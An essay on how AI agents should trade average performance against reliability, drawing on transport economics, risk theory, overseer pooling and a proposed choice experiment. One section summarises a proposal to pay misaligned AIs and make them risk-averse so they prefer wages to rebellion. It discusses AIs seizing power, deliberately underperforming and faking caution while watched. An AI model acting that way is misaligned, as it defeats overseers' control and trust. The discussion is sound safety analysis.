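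In the model, making a system larger reduces all its errors in proportion and leaves it as uneven as before. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) offers a small piece of evidence, in an illustration that compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro on one mathematics test and one set of visual puzzles. Error rates fall from 12% to 5% in mathematics and from 59% to 25% on the puzzles, so errors on the puzzles remain about five times as common, as the model predicts. The paper's jaggedness index, however, falls from 1.50 to 0.91, which suggests a smoother system. This index is the standard deviation of a system's scores across tasks, after each score is rescaled by how much people vary on that task. Two tasks can't settle whether systems become more even as they improve, but they show that the answer depends on whether one compares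 differences or ratios.

Gans also assumes that an update never makes the system worse at anything, so users can safely keep relying on it wherever it worked before. But they may miss its improvements. Someone who stopped using an agent for contract summaries because it kept getting them wrong won't benefit from a new version that gets them right unless she tries again. Retraining a real system can also make it worse at some tasks, so her knowledge of its old strengths could mislead her. After each update, she would do well to test a few tasks she relies on it for and a few she has given up on.

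## What overseers should prefer

An overseer (a developer, deploying organisation or regulator responsible for a system other people use) may have reason to accept more variation on each task than a single user would. A client who orders one report from an AI agent cares about that report, but the company that runs the agent is responsible for thousands, and much of the variation between reports can cancel out in the total. This reason is weaker if tasks tend to go wrong together, and it doesn't apply to harm to people who never chose the system.

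### Pooling and correlated failure

Agent A from the consultancy example scores 100 on 90% of reports and 0 on the rest, so it averages 90 with a standard deviation of 30. If every pair of reports has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average score over n reports is

30 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When failures are independent, ρ is 0, and the standard deviation of Agent A's average score over 1,000 reports is about 0.95. Agent B always scores 85, and the chance that A's average falls below that is less than one in a million. An overseer who cares only about the total would choose A.

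With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 9.5, ten times as large. Even a million reports would barely reduce it, because ρ does not depend on n. Suppose A normally fails on 7% of reports, but in one month out of ten a faulty update raises the rate to 38%. That produces a correlation of 0.1. A still averages 90 in the long run. It beats B in nine months out of ten, with an average of 93, but averages 62 in the tenth.

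Copies of one model are prone to failing together because they share the same gaps in training, receive the same updates and are vulnerable to the same tricks. Human clerks also make mistakes, but a thousand of them seldom start making the same one at the same time. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few models from a few companies could come to make decisions that millions of people now make separately. They cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can do.

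Consistency can make this problem worse. Agents X and Y from the earlier example both solve 70% of tasks, but X succeeds at random on each try, while Y always solves the same tasks. If 1,000 people need help with the same new tax form, X will succeed for about 700 of them, give or take 14. Y has a 70% chance of succeeding for everyone and a 30% chance of failing everyone. An overseer who can't test Y on the form first may prefer X to avoid that risk. An overseer who can test Y needs only one trial to learn whether it can handle the form, and can withhold it if it can't.

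Overseers can also reduce the correlation. If they send half of the 1,000 reports to a second model with the same average and spread as A, but whose failures are unrelated to A's, the standard deviation of the average falls from 9.5 to 6.8. But if the second model averages 80, the overall average drops by 5 points, as much as it would if they switched entirely to B. They may lose less by releasing each update to a small group first, so that a faulty one spoils fewer reports.

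### Repeating a risk and sharing it

Pooling seems to imply that a gamble worth refusing once can be worth taking many times. The economist Paul Samuelson examined this idea in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). He had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. A set of 100 bets wins $5,000 on average and loses money overall less than once in 2,000 times.

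Samuelson proved that these answers are inconsistent under expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the series could bring him to. After 99 bets, he would refuse the hundredth, so he must prefer 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning rules out the ninety-ninth bet, and so on back to the first. Repetition narrows the spread of the average result per bet, but it widens the spread of the total, from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for 100.

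Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this inconsistency need not trouble the designers of AI systems, because different people make the single choice and the repeated one. In her example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three people or nobody. She thinks a human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably save the one. But a designer who settles 100 independent cases at once can expect to save 150 people by gambling, compared with 100 by playing safe. Each gamble saves either two more people than the safe choice or one fewer, the same proportions as in Samuelson's bet. So, as with that bet, 100 gambles turn out worse than 100 safe choices less than once in 2,000 times.

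Thoma concludes that designers and regulators who control enough similar decisions should make agents risk-neutral in each one. The number needed depends on the gamble. In one version she considers, the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 cases, gambling would save fewer people than the safe option about 46% of the time. Bringing that chance below 0.5% would take more than 30,000 cases.

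The argument also assumes that rescue attempts succeed or fail independently, which they may not if the centres use copies of one model. Suppose all 100 rescue centres rely on a model whose estimates rest on the same untested assumption, so that either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The designer then faces the coordinator's original choice at 100 times the scale, between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody.

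Samuelson observed that insurers make risk bearable by dividing it among many people, rather than by adding more risks. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied this idea to public spending in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). They showed that if a government divides a project's gains and losses among enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk approaches zero. The government should then judge the project by its average return, even if every taxpayer is risk-averse.

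The reason is that the cost of risk falls faster than the size of each share. For someone with exponential utility and normally distributed results, spread costs a/2 times the variance. If n people take equal shares of a project with standard deviation σ, the total cost is

n × (a/2) × (σ/n)² = (a/2) × σ²/n

With a = 0.0001 per dollar and a standard deviation of $10,000, the risk costs a sole owner $5,000. If 1,000 people share the risk equally, it costs each of them half a cent, or $5 in total.

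Arrow and Lind's result holds only if the project's return is unrelated to the taxpayers' other income and the public shares the gains and losses. AI failures often don't meet the second condition. If one client gets nothing while the other nine get perfect reports, that client bears the whole loss, even though the overseer sees a good average.

A guarantee could spread the loss across all clients. If the consultancy charged each client 10 points' worth of money and paid 100 to anyone whose report failed, every client would end up with a certain 90, better than B's 85. But with 1,000 clients and the faulty updates described above, the consultancy would collect 10,000 points a month and pay out about 7,000 in a normal month and 38,000 in a bad one. It would break even over ten months, provided it had enough reserves to survive the bad month coming first. A guarantee is also no use if money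 can't make up for the harm.

### Costs to outsiders and unattended agents

Failures can also harm people who are neither users nor overseers. In Fosgerau's example of two people travelling to a meeting, when one is late, the other loses time too. An agent that sends a wrong invoice similarly wastes the recipient's time, and its user may not take this loss into account.

Suppose each failed report costs the consultancy 30 points in extra work. A is then worth 87 to the firm, which is still more than B. If each failure also costs other people 40 points, A is worth only 83 to everyone combined, so even a regulator with no dislike of risk should prefer B. Pooling reports doesn't reduce this loss. Over 1,000 reports, outsiders lose about 4,000 points, and the independence of the failures only makes that total more certain.

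A user's caution can endanger others too. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late. Her self-driving car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Speeding would make her arrival more predictable but put other road users at greater risk.

Agents that take more risks than most people might also force people to take more risks themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to driving in Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit and cautious drivers have to speed because going much slower would be dangerous. In a market full of bold AI buyers, a cautious person might have to take risks she dislikes or stay out.

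Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, but a customer service agent's mistakes take effect at once. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten of its failures, only 1% of tasks go wrong, and an unsupervised agent would need a 99% success rate to match that. Whether 90% is acceptable also depends on how much harm the failures cause, and it would probably be fine for an agent that sorts holiday photos.

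An overseer can also expect too much of a reviewer. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The safety driver had completed the route more than 70 times. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds before impact. US investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but they called such behaviour typical of "automation complacency" and also criticised Uber's safety culture. If a bored reviewer catches only half of the 90% agent's failures, 5% of tasks go wrong instead of the 1% the overseer expected.

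Industries where failures can kill usually set separate limits for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition for AI agents too. Testing alone can hardly establish such low rates. A developer would need about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

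### Whose attitude to risk counts

Even when an agent's actions affect only its user, someone has to decide how cautious it should be. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two approaches. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user chooses among the tools on offer.

The case for proxies is strongest if people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask what a cautious client loses if her financial adviser secretly gambles her retirement savings and wins. She has lost nothing if caution is only her strategy for having enough money, but if she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her despite the profit. Matching the user's attitude to risk also matters when an agent writes emails or arranges meetings in the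 user's name, because a much bolder agent would misrepresent the user to everyone it dealt with.

But a proxy that faithfully copies its user's attitudes to risk will copy recklessness too. Few people would accept a self-driving car that cuts across lanes because its owner does. A user's attitudes can also conflict with one another. Someone who dislikes every short-term loss may choose only safe investments and end up with too little to retire on, which she also wanted to avoid. A proxy that copied her month-by-month choices would leave her with the same shortfall.

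Tools avoid some of these problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare them to the investment funds in a workplace pension plan, where experts choose the options and publish each one's record. In one broker's illustration for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a standard deviation of 9.1% and a worst loss of 14.0%, while an aggressive one returned 10.0% with a standard deviation of 20.5% and a worst loss of 44.4%. Developers of AI travel agents could similarly publish how many flights each version misses and how long its users wait at airports, though this is harder for a proxy that behaves differently for every user.

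But a menu can't fit everyone, and the developer has to decide which options are too risky to offer. Some users will find that paternalistic. It also gives companies control, with little democratic oversight, over choices that people used to make for themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest compromises between the two approaches, such as a proxy that copies its user only within set limits, or a default that each user can partly adjust.

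Thoma shows why responsibility is hard to divide between designers and owners under either approach. If designers make cars as cautious as individual drivers want, and more people die overall as a result, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the total. If the cars are risk-neutral, it seems unfair to blame an owner whose car took a risk and saved nobody when it could have saved one person for certain. She didn't choose that risk and might never have agreed to it.

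Developers also need a default for users whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule of assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak's example is a driver who is late to collect her carpool because she stopped to fix broken seat belts. She doesn't need her passengers' permission to be late, but she would need it to drive them without seat belts, even if they would all have preferred that.

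Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that Buchak's rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. Suppose some users are risk-neutral and the rest are cautious, with exponential utility and a = 0.02. Agent B is worth 85 points to everyone, while Agent A is worth 90 to a risk-neutral user and 75.3 to a cautious one. Each risk-neutral user therefore loses 5 points if B is the default, and each cautious user loses 9.7 if A is. If a point matters equally to everyone, A is the better default once about two-thirds of users are risk-neutral. Under Buchak's rule, B would be the default even if only one user in a hundred were cautious.

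Seat belts are a special case because the possible loss is so much larger than the inconvenience. For ordinary paperwork, a default that reflects the actual mix of users seems more sensible, especially if users can change it.

### Rules and judgement

An overseer can make an agent easier to predict by giving it firm rules. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that must verify every caller's identity. One caller volunteers her booking reference, so the agent skips the check and changes her booking correctly. No harm follows, since she is the account holder, but a thief who guessed a reference could avoid the check in the same way. A strict rule would prevent the agent from skipping the check, and the airline could audit compliance without judging every call on its merits.

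The rule goes wrong in cases that its writers didn't foresee. A stranded passenger whose phone and documents have been stolen may be unable to pass the check, even if her identity is obvious. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on 20 calls in 1,000, at a cost of $10 each, while an agent using its judgement makes 2 mistakes in 1,000. The rule is cheaper only if each of the agent's mistakes costs more than $100. That threshold falls if fraudsters learn how to cause such mistakes, because a story that fools one copy of the agent will probably fool the others, making mistakes more frequent.

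In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training to explain how they should behave and why. The constitution relies mainly on the models' judgement but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic argues that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to argue around, while judgement adapts better to new situations. It therefore favours rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be sound enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

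The prohibitions limit what Claude itself may do. They don't require it to prevent other people's attacks by any available means, so it can always comply by declining to act. Anthropic accepts that following a prohibition may occasionally be wrong. That is reasonable if such cases are rare and wrongly making an exception could kill thousands of people.

Narrow rules can make an agent's behaviour less predictable outside the situations they cover. Anthropic gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping, and then behave that way elsewhere.

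### AIs that are cautious about their own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a different use for risk aversion, which is to protect against an AI whose goals are not the ones its developers intended. Such an AI might try to seize power because it would have little to lose. Forethought suggests paying AIs for their work and training them to be risk-averse about their own money and computing power, so that they prefer a modest but likely payment to a risky rebellion.

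Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will keep a promise to pay it. A risk-neutral AI would want about 98% of the universe, because a 51% chance of that is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of everything. With the exponential utility function that Forethought recommends and a = 0.01 per dollar, even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1, so the AI cooperates if

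0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

The payment x has to be about $394, which is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. If a is one millionth, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable AI. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty rather than wait for a larger but less certain wage.

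An AI that is cautious about its own pay need not be cautious on a user's behalf. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with her own savings but whose bonus encourages her to take sensible risks with the fund's money. An AI's pay can encourage it in the same way. Suppose it can write a report by Agent A's method, which scores 100 nine times in ten and otherwise 0, or by Agent B's, which always scores 85. If it earns $1 a point and its risk-aversion parameter a is 0.01, its expected utility is 0.569 with A's method and 0.573 with B's, so it chooses B's. If it instead earns $69.31 for a score of 100, $55.34 for 85 and nothing for 0, its expected utility is 0.450 with A's method and 0.425 with B's, so it chooses A's, as a risk-neutral client would want.

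Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs would be about as useful as others. An AI that gains little utility from each extra dollar would not necessarily work less hard for it, because the utility function describes choices between gambles, not effort. Payment might also discourage an AI from deliberately underperforming. If finishing a task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, an AI with risk aversion a = 0.01 would finish the task for $1.99.

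Paying an AI for its work works best when developers can recognise good work. AI safety research is hard to judge, so Forethought suggests paying for it later, once people can evaluate it. If the payment is due in five years, the $394 becomes $633. The AI would also have to believe that good work was more likely to earn the money than bad work that looked good.

An AI with exponential utility also stays just as cautious when it gets richer or faces the same temptation every day, so Samuelson's proof helps the developers here.

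Forethought acknowledges that the plan fails if an AI is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. It also acknowledges that an AI that learns caution from small gambles may not be cautious when it has a chance to take over the world, although it reports that early experiments found substantial but imperfect transfer to very high stakes. Forethought advises against giving an AI with this kind of risk aversion the sole aim of maximising human welfare, because the AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction that slightly raised the risk of catastrophe.

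Critics add that a cautious AI might wait to attempt a takeover until it was strong enough to be almost sure of success. Forethought replies that developers could use that time to buy safety research and pay AIs to reveal their real goals. Critics also argue that a bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would warn the world much more clearly than an AI that quietly accepted a payment. The serious drawback is that its attempt might succeed.

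Other critics doubt that payment would get an AI's best work on problems its developers can't yet judge, and some worry that an AI could fake caution during training. The worry about faking is the hardest to dismiss, because an AI that already planned to rebel would have good reason to choose the safe $4 over an even chance of $10 while it thought its developers were watching.

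## How to elicit the trade-off people want

A developer who wants to know how much average performance users would give up for steadier results can ask them or watch what they do. Transport economists have tried both, and their results often differ. Changing the form of a survey question can raise the estimated value of reliability about tenfold, and real toll payments have implied a value of time more than twice as high as survey answers did.

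### Three disagreements

Börjesson and colleagues recruited passengers on the Stockholm metro and commuter trains in October 2009. Of these, 1,260 returned a questionnaire with two sets of four choices between trips. In the first set, each trip had a fixed start time, duration and fare, so passengers knew when they would arrive. In the second, each trip had a fare, a timetabled duration and a risk of delay, such as 45 minutes once every other month.

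The first set shows how much passengers mind arriving early or late, and the step model uses this to predict how much they value avoiding delays. The second set measures that value directly. The model predicted €10.90 per hour of average delay, where a 40-minute delay on one trip in 40 counts as one minute. But passengers who faced a 2.5% risk of delay valued avoiding an hour of average delay at €45.10, just over four times the prediction. With the slope model, the measured value was nine to ten times the prediction. Fosgerau's figure of 5 to 10 times covers both models. The value of ordinary travel time was similar in both sets, at €6.70 an hour in the first and €6.00 in the second.

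In *Testing the slope model of scheduling preferences on stated preference data*, Abegaz, Hjorth and Rich (2017) removed most of the differences between the two sets of questions. Every trip in both sets had a cost and two possible travel times with stated probabilities, but only one set gave a departure time. The value of variability was still about ten times higher when respondents could choose when to leave.

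The third disagreement is between surveys and behaviour. In *Valuing Time and Reliability*, Brownstone and Small (2004) reviewed studies of two Californian toll roads. On State Route 91, drivers' real choices implied a median value of time of $20 an hour, but their answers to hypothetical questions implied only $9. On Interstate 15, among drivers who already had the electronic tag, the figures were $40 and $16. There is no such comparison for reliability, because its value was measured per delayed trip in the State Route 91 survey and per hour in the behavioural data.

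A reliability ratio from a survey could therefore be too high because the questions about delay may inflate the value of reliability, and because the survey may understate the value of time. Suppose a survey estimates that drivers value reliability at $8 an hour and time at $10, a ratio of 0.8. If the reliability figure is right but drivers value their time at $20, the true ratio is 0.4.

### Why the answers differ

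People often give small probabilities too much weight. If passengers treated a 2.5% risk of delay as about 10%, that would produce the fourfold gap in Stockholm. But at the survey's 20% risk, passengers still valued average delay at €31.70 an hour. Overweighting could explain that only if they treated 20% as nearly 60%, which is hard to believe. Abegaz and colleagues' respondents saw probabilities in both sets of questions, so overweighting should have affected both.

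Loss aversion could also contribute. It means people mind falling short of a reference point more than they enjoy beating it by the same amount, and a timetable is an obvious reference point. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that being delayed may feel worse than merely arriving late. A developer could accidentally create the same effect when describing an agent. "Usually takes 20 minutes but sometimes 50 minutes longer" sounds worse than "takes up to 70 minutes but usually finishes 50 minutes sooner", although both describe the same agent.

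A third possible cause, suggested by Fosgerau, is that passengers who know their arrival time in advance can reschedule. The first set of questions in Stockholm may therefore have measured only how much passengers mind being late when they have notice. Börjesson and colleagues argue that no survey can avoid this problem, because nobody can choose a late arrival while pretending not to know about it. Questions about AI agents need to state when the user would learn of a delay, because a report that will miss its noon deadline does less harm if the user finds out at nine.

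Asking about delays also draws attention to them, so respondents may forget what else matters about a trip. Some may exaggerate how much delays bother them in the hope that the operator will run its trains on time.

The way a survey displays spread matters too. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's Department for Transport, compares reliability ratios from several national surveys. The table shows the ratios for car trips.

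| Survey | Display of spread | Commuting | Business | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2009–11 | An earlier format | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Netherlands, 2022 | A few equally likely times | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Norway, 2018 | Much the same | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| UK, 2014 | Much the same | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Germany, 2012–13 | Percentages of early, punctual and late arrivals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

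Dekker and colleagues attribute the fall in the Dutch ratios partly to the new display and partly to a new method of analysis. Germany's ratio may be higher because of its display, though German drivers may also differ from the others. The three surveys that listed equally likely times all give ratios well below 0.91, the median that Carrion and Levinson found among older studies.

Real choices also need interpretation. Brownstone and Small offer two reasons why drivers pay more than their survey answers suggest. Drivers may plan to use the free lanes but leave home too late and need the express lanes, a situation they wouldn't foresee when answering a survey. They may also misjudge delays, since drivers on both roads thought the express lanes saved about twice as much time as the lanes actually did. Someone who remembers a 10-minute delay as 20 minutes will react to a hypothetical 20-minute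 delay as she would to a real 10-minute one, so her survey answers will make her value of time look half as large as it is.

The first explanation fits the later finding that drivers on Interstate 10 pay mainly for urgency. Part of the gap may therefore come from models of toll data that count urgency as value of time.

### Using real choices first

Fosgerau concludes that researchers should move towards studying real choices as far as they can. Respondents to surveys about random travel times have to absorb a lot of information at once, while commuters repeat the same trip for years and can learn from their mistakes.

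He also warns against leaving reliability out until better estimates arrive. That would set its value at zero, which favours projects that do nothing to improve it. Developers who train an agent only for average performance because they are unsure what users want also set the value at zero. For work with a deadline, a rough positive ratio is a better starting point. Zero may be closer to the truth for casual forecasts, where many of Dietvorst's participants preferred the more variable model.

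Dekker and colleagues think that surveys will probably keep an advantage for valuing reliability, because its effect is hard to isolate in real trips. They suggest taking the value of time from behaviour and using surveys to estimate what other features are worth relative to it. This is practical, but it works only if a survey distorts the values of time and reliability in the same proportion. In Stockholm, the form of the question changed one of these values at least fourfold and barely changed the other.

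### Four methods for AI

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and the researcher uses a statistical model to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The researcher can vary the average and the spread independently, which rarely happens in real products. The options must cover a wide enough range. In the UK survey, 26% of respondents always chose the cheaper trip or always chose the faster one, so their answers reveal little about where they would switch. The 2022 Dutch survey cut this share to 7% with more questions and a wider range of prices.

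A bid measures how much a person values one option at a time. Anthis and colleagues used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which a participant states the most she would pay to use a tool and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays that price and uses the tool. Otherwise she keeps her money. She does best to bid exactly what the tool is worth to her. If it is worth 25 cents and she bids 35, she may have to pay 30, and if she bids 15, she may miss a chance to buy at 20.

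To measure the value of reliability, researchers could collect bids on agents with the same average completion time but different spreads. One weakness is that participants lose very little money by bidding carelessly. Suppose an agent is worth 25 cents to a participant, and she buys it at a random price, spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, if her bid is at least that high. Bidding 20 cents instead of 25 loses her a quarter of a cent on average.

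Developers can also observe when users check an agent's work or switch to another agent, but these choices depend on what users believe about the agent as well as what they prefer. Suppose a user spends five minutes checking every draft, and one draft in 20 contains a mistake. She spends 100 minutes checking for each mistake she finds, so avoiding a mistake seems to be worth at least that much to her. But if she believes that one draft in five contains a mistake, her checking implies only that avoiding one is worth at least 25 minutes. Similarly, a user who drops an agent after one bad failure may dislike unpredictable performance, or she may have decided that the agent's average performance is worse than she thought.

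Finally, developers can ask users what a bad result would lead to and use the answers directly in a model of their losses, but the wording of the question matters. About half of the Stockholm passengers said they had to be somewhere by a certain time, yet they placed no higher value on avoiding delays than the others did. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that most people have some constraints but few are absolute. Passengers with a fixed time had also planned to arrive 15 minutes early on average. Asking a user whether she has a deadline may therefore reveal little. It would be better to ask what she would lose if a report came an hour late, and how much warning she would need to avoid that loss.

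### Inferring one user's attitude to risk

An agent that works for one person needs to know that person's preferences, which may be far from the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the possible signals of these preferences and put most trust in people's actual behaviour and in how they describe their general willingness to take risks. They advise against relying on choices between hypothetical gambles.

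One standard test of risk preference lists ten pairs of gambles. In each pair, the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% down the list. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble on the fifth line, and a risk-averse person switches later. People were more cautious when they played for real money, especially large sums, than when the choices were hypothetical. Different tests can also rank the same people in a different order.

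General questions about risk work better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks predicted their behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Their ratings for different parts of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated with each other at about 0.5, and a single underlying trait could explain about 60% of the variation. The rest depends on the situation, so someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may still be careful with her pension.

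Behaviour can also mislead an observer who doesn't know which other options the user considered. If she books a slow, dependable flight, her assistant may conclude that she is cautious when she never saw the faster one. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining observation with short follow-up questions.

Language models could try to infer a user's attitude to risk from what they know about her, but the evidence that this works is weak so far. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models 400 descriptions of imaginary people and asked the models about each person's attitude to risk as an investor. One of them, Llama-3-8B, classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and it rated older people as more cautious than younger ones.

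Liu and colleagues regard these results as reasonable because earlier research found differences in the same direction. But another language model wrote the descriptions, so there were no real choices to compare with the answers. A model can reproduce a difference between groups without being able to judge any individual, and one that labels almost all women risk-averse may just be applying a stereotype. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the same ethical concern about using population averages to decide how cautious an agent should be.

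In a harder test, the models had to choose between gambles and guaranteed amounts as each imaginary person would. The differences between men and women and between age groups largely disappeared. Liu and colleagues then trained the models on statements that matched each person's supposed attitude and reported a significant improvement on complex tasks. But the training labels came from the models' own answers to the first question, so the training could also have reinforced any stereotypes in those answers.

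An agent that has some information about its user may still give that information the wrong weight. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The models were generally willing to pay more for extras than hotel guests in an earlier study. Examples of expensive past choices raised the amount they would pay further, and describing the user as a student on a budget lowered it.

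Such shifts are useful if the information is accurate, but an agent could draw the wrong conclusion from a few unusual bookings. A developer could test for this by giving the user and her agent the same choices and comparing the trade-offs their answers imply.

### An experiment with AI agents

The following experiment would estimate a reliability ratio for one kind of task. Participants hire an agent to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report. Every report passes the same quality check before delivery, so the agents differ only in price and completion time. For each agent, participants see the price and how long each of its last five jobs took.

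| | Fast agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Last five jobs (minutes) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 70 | 34, 34, 34, 34, 44 |
| Average | 30 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 4 |
| Price | $2 | $2 |

A list has average m and standard deviation s if four jobs take m − s/2 minutes and the fifth takes m + 2s. Each participant makes about ten choices. Averages, standard deviations and prices vary independently across these choices, to avoid the problem on the Katy Freeway in Houston, where the slow periods were also the unreliable ones. At the end, a computer picks one of the choices and carries it out. The participant pays the price from a budget she received at the start and waits for a time drawn at random from the five on the list.

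The analysis gives each agent a utility that falls with its average time, its standard deviation and its price:

U = −(b₁ × average) − (b₂ × standard deviation) − (b₃ × price)

A logit model then converts the difference in utility into a probability:

chance of choosing the steady agent = 1 / (1 + e^(U_fast − U_steady))

If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. A computer finds the values of b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best fit all the participants' choices. Cutting the average by one minute adds b₁ to utility, and cutting the standard deviation by one minute adds b₂, so

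reliability ratio = b₂ / b₁

Dividing either coefficient by b₃ gives its value in dollars. Brownstone and Small report a survey model for State Route 91 with coefficients of 0.104 per minute and 0.497 per dollar. Their ratio is about 21 cents a minute, or $12.55 an hour. Only ratios are comparable between experiments, because if one group of participants answers less randomly than another, all its coefficients will be larger, even if both groups want the same trade-off.

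Suppose the experiment gives b₁ = 0.10 per minute, b₂ = 0.06 per minute and b₃ = 0.50 per dollar. These numbers are invented. They imply the following:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time | 0.10 / 0.50 | $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour |
| Value of reliability | 0.06 / 0.50 | $0.12 a minute, or $7.20 an hour |
| Reliability ratio | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Utility of the fast agent | −3.0 − 1.2 − 1.0 | −5.20 |
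| Utility of the steady agent | −3.6 − 0.24 − 1.0 | −4.84 |
| Share choosing the steady agent | 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36)) | 59% |

The steady agent could charge 72 cents more before the two became equally popular.

The ratio would be less certain than either coefficient. If b₁ and b₂ each had a standard error of 0.01 and their errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.37 to 0.83. The ratio could also be misleading if participants can do something else while they wait, since this could lower b₁. If b₁ were only 0.02, the ratio would be 3, although people would still pay the same $7.20 an hour for reliability. Researchers should therefore report the dollar values as well.

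An average ratio may also describe few users. When Brownstone and Small let preferences differ between drivers in their survey model, the model fit much better, even though the average value of time fell by less than 50 cents an hour. Letting preferences differ in a model of AI users would likewise show how many want a steadier agent.

A few additions would test the explanations for the disagreements in transport. Half of the participants could have a deadline and lose part of their payment if they miss it. If those without a deadline also accept a worse average for steadier times, the loss of payment can't be their reason. Some participants could see a chart of the times or the percentage of jobs that are late, to show how much the display affects their choices.

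Participants could also choose between two agents that both average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 20. One takes 50 minutes four times and 100 once, while the other takes 70 minutes four times and 20 once. The utility function gives both the same value. If participants clearly prefer one of them, the standard deviation is the wrong measure.

Participants should also have the option of doing the report themselves. The Stockholm survey let passengers cancel the trip, and including those answers almost doubled the estimated value of avoiding delays. Börjesson and colleagues left those answers out of their final estimates because the models that included them were inconsistent.

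This setting is still artificial, but it follows Clatterbuck and colleagues' advice to ask about the relevant kind of task and make the choices resemble real ones. The developer could then offer both agents in a real product and randomly vary the extra price of the steady one between users. Because this price would be random, unlike a toll that rises with traffic, the developer could measure how users respond to price alone.

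### Ways to specify the answer

The developer still has to turn what users want into an instruction for the agent. The most compact instruction is a reliability ratio. At a ratio of 0.6, the fast agent counts as 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 42 minutes and the steady agent as 36 + 0.6 × 4 = 38.4 minutes, so the steady agent is better. But the ratio doesn't account for when the user needs the report.

A deadline with a penalty includes that information. Suppose missing the deadline harms the user as much as 40 extra minutes of waiting. For each agent, the table shows the average time plus this penalty multiplied by the chance of being late.

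| Deadline | Fast agent | Steady agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 38 | 44 | Fast |
| 60 minutes | 38 | 36 | Steady |
| 75 minutes | 30 | 36 | Fast |

With a 40-minute deadline, each agent is late one time in five, so the user gains nothing from the steady agent's extra minutes. With a 75-minute deadline, neither agent is ever late. Someone relying on the ratio would choose the steady agent in all three cases.

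However, this form requires the user to state a deadline and a penalty for every task. It also leaves out any worry or planning that uncertainty causes before the deadline. A fixed penalty is the same whether a report is one minute late or three hours late. A penalty for each late minute would correct this, but the user would have to supply another number.

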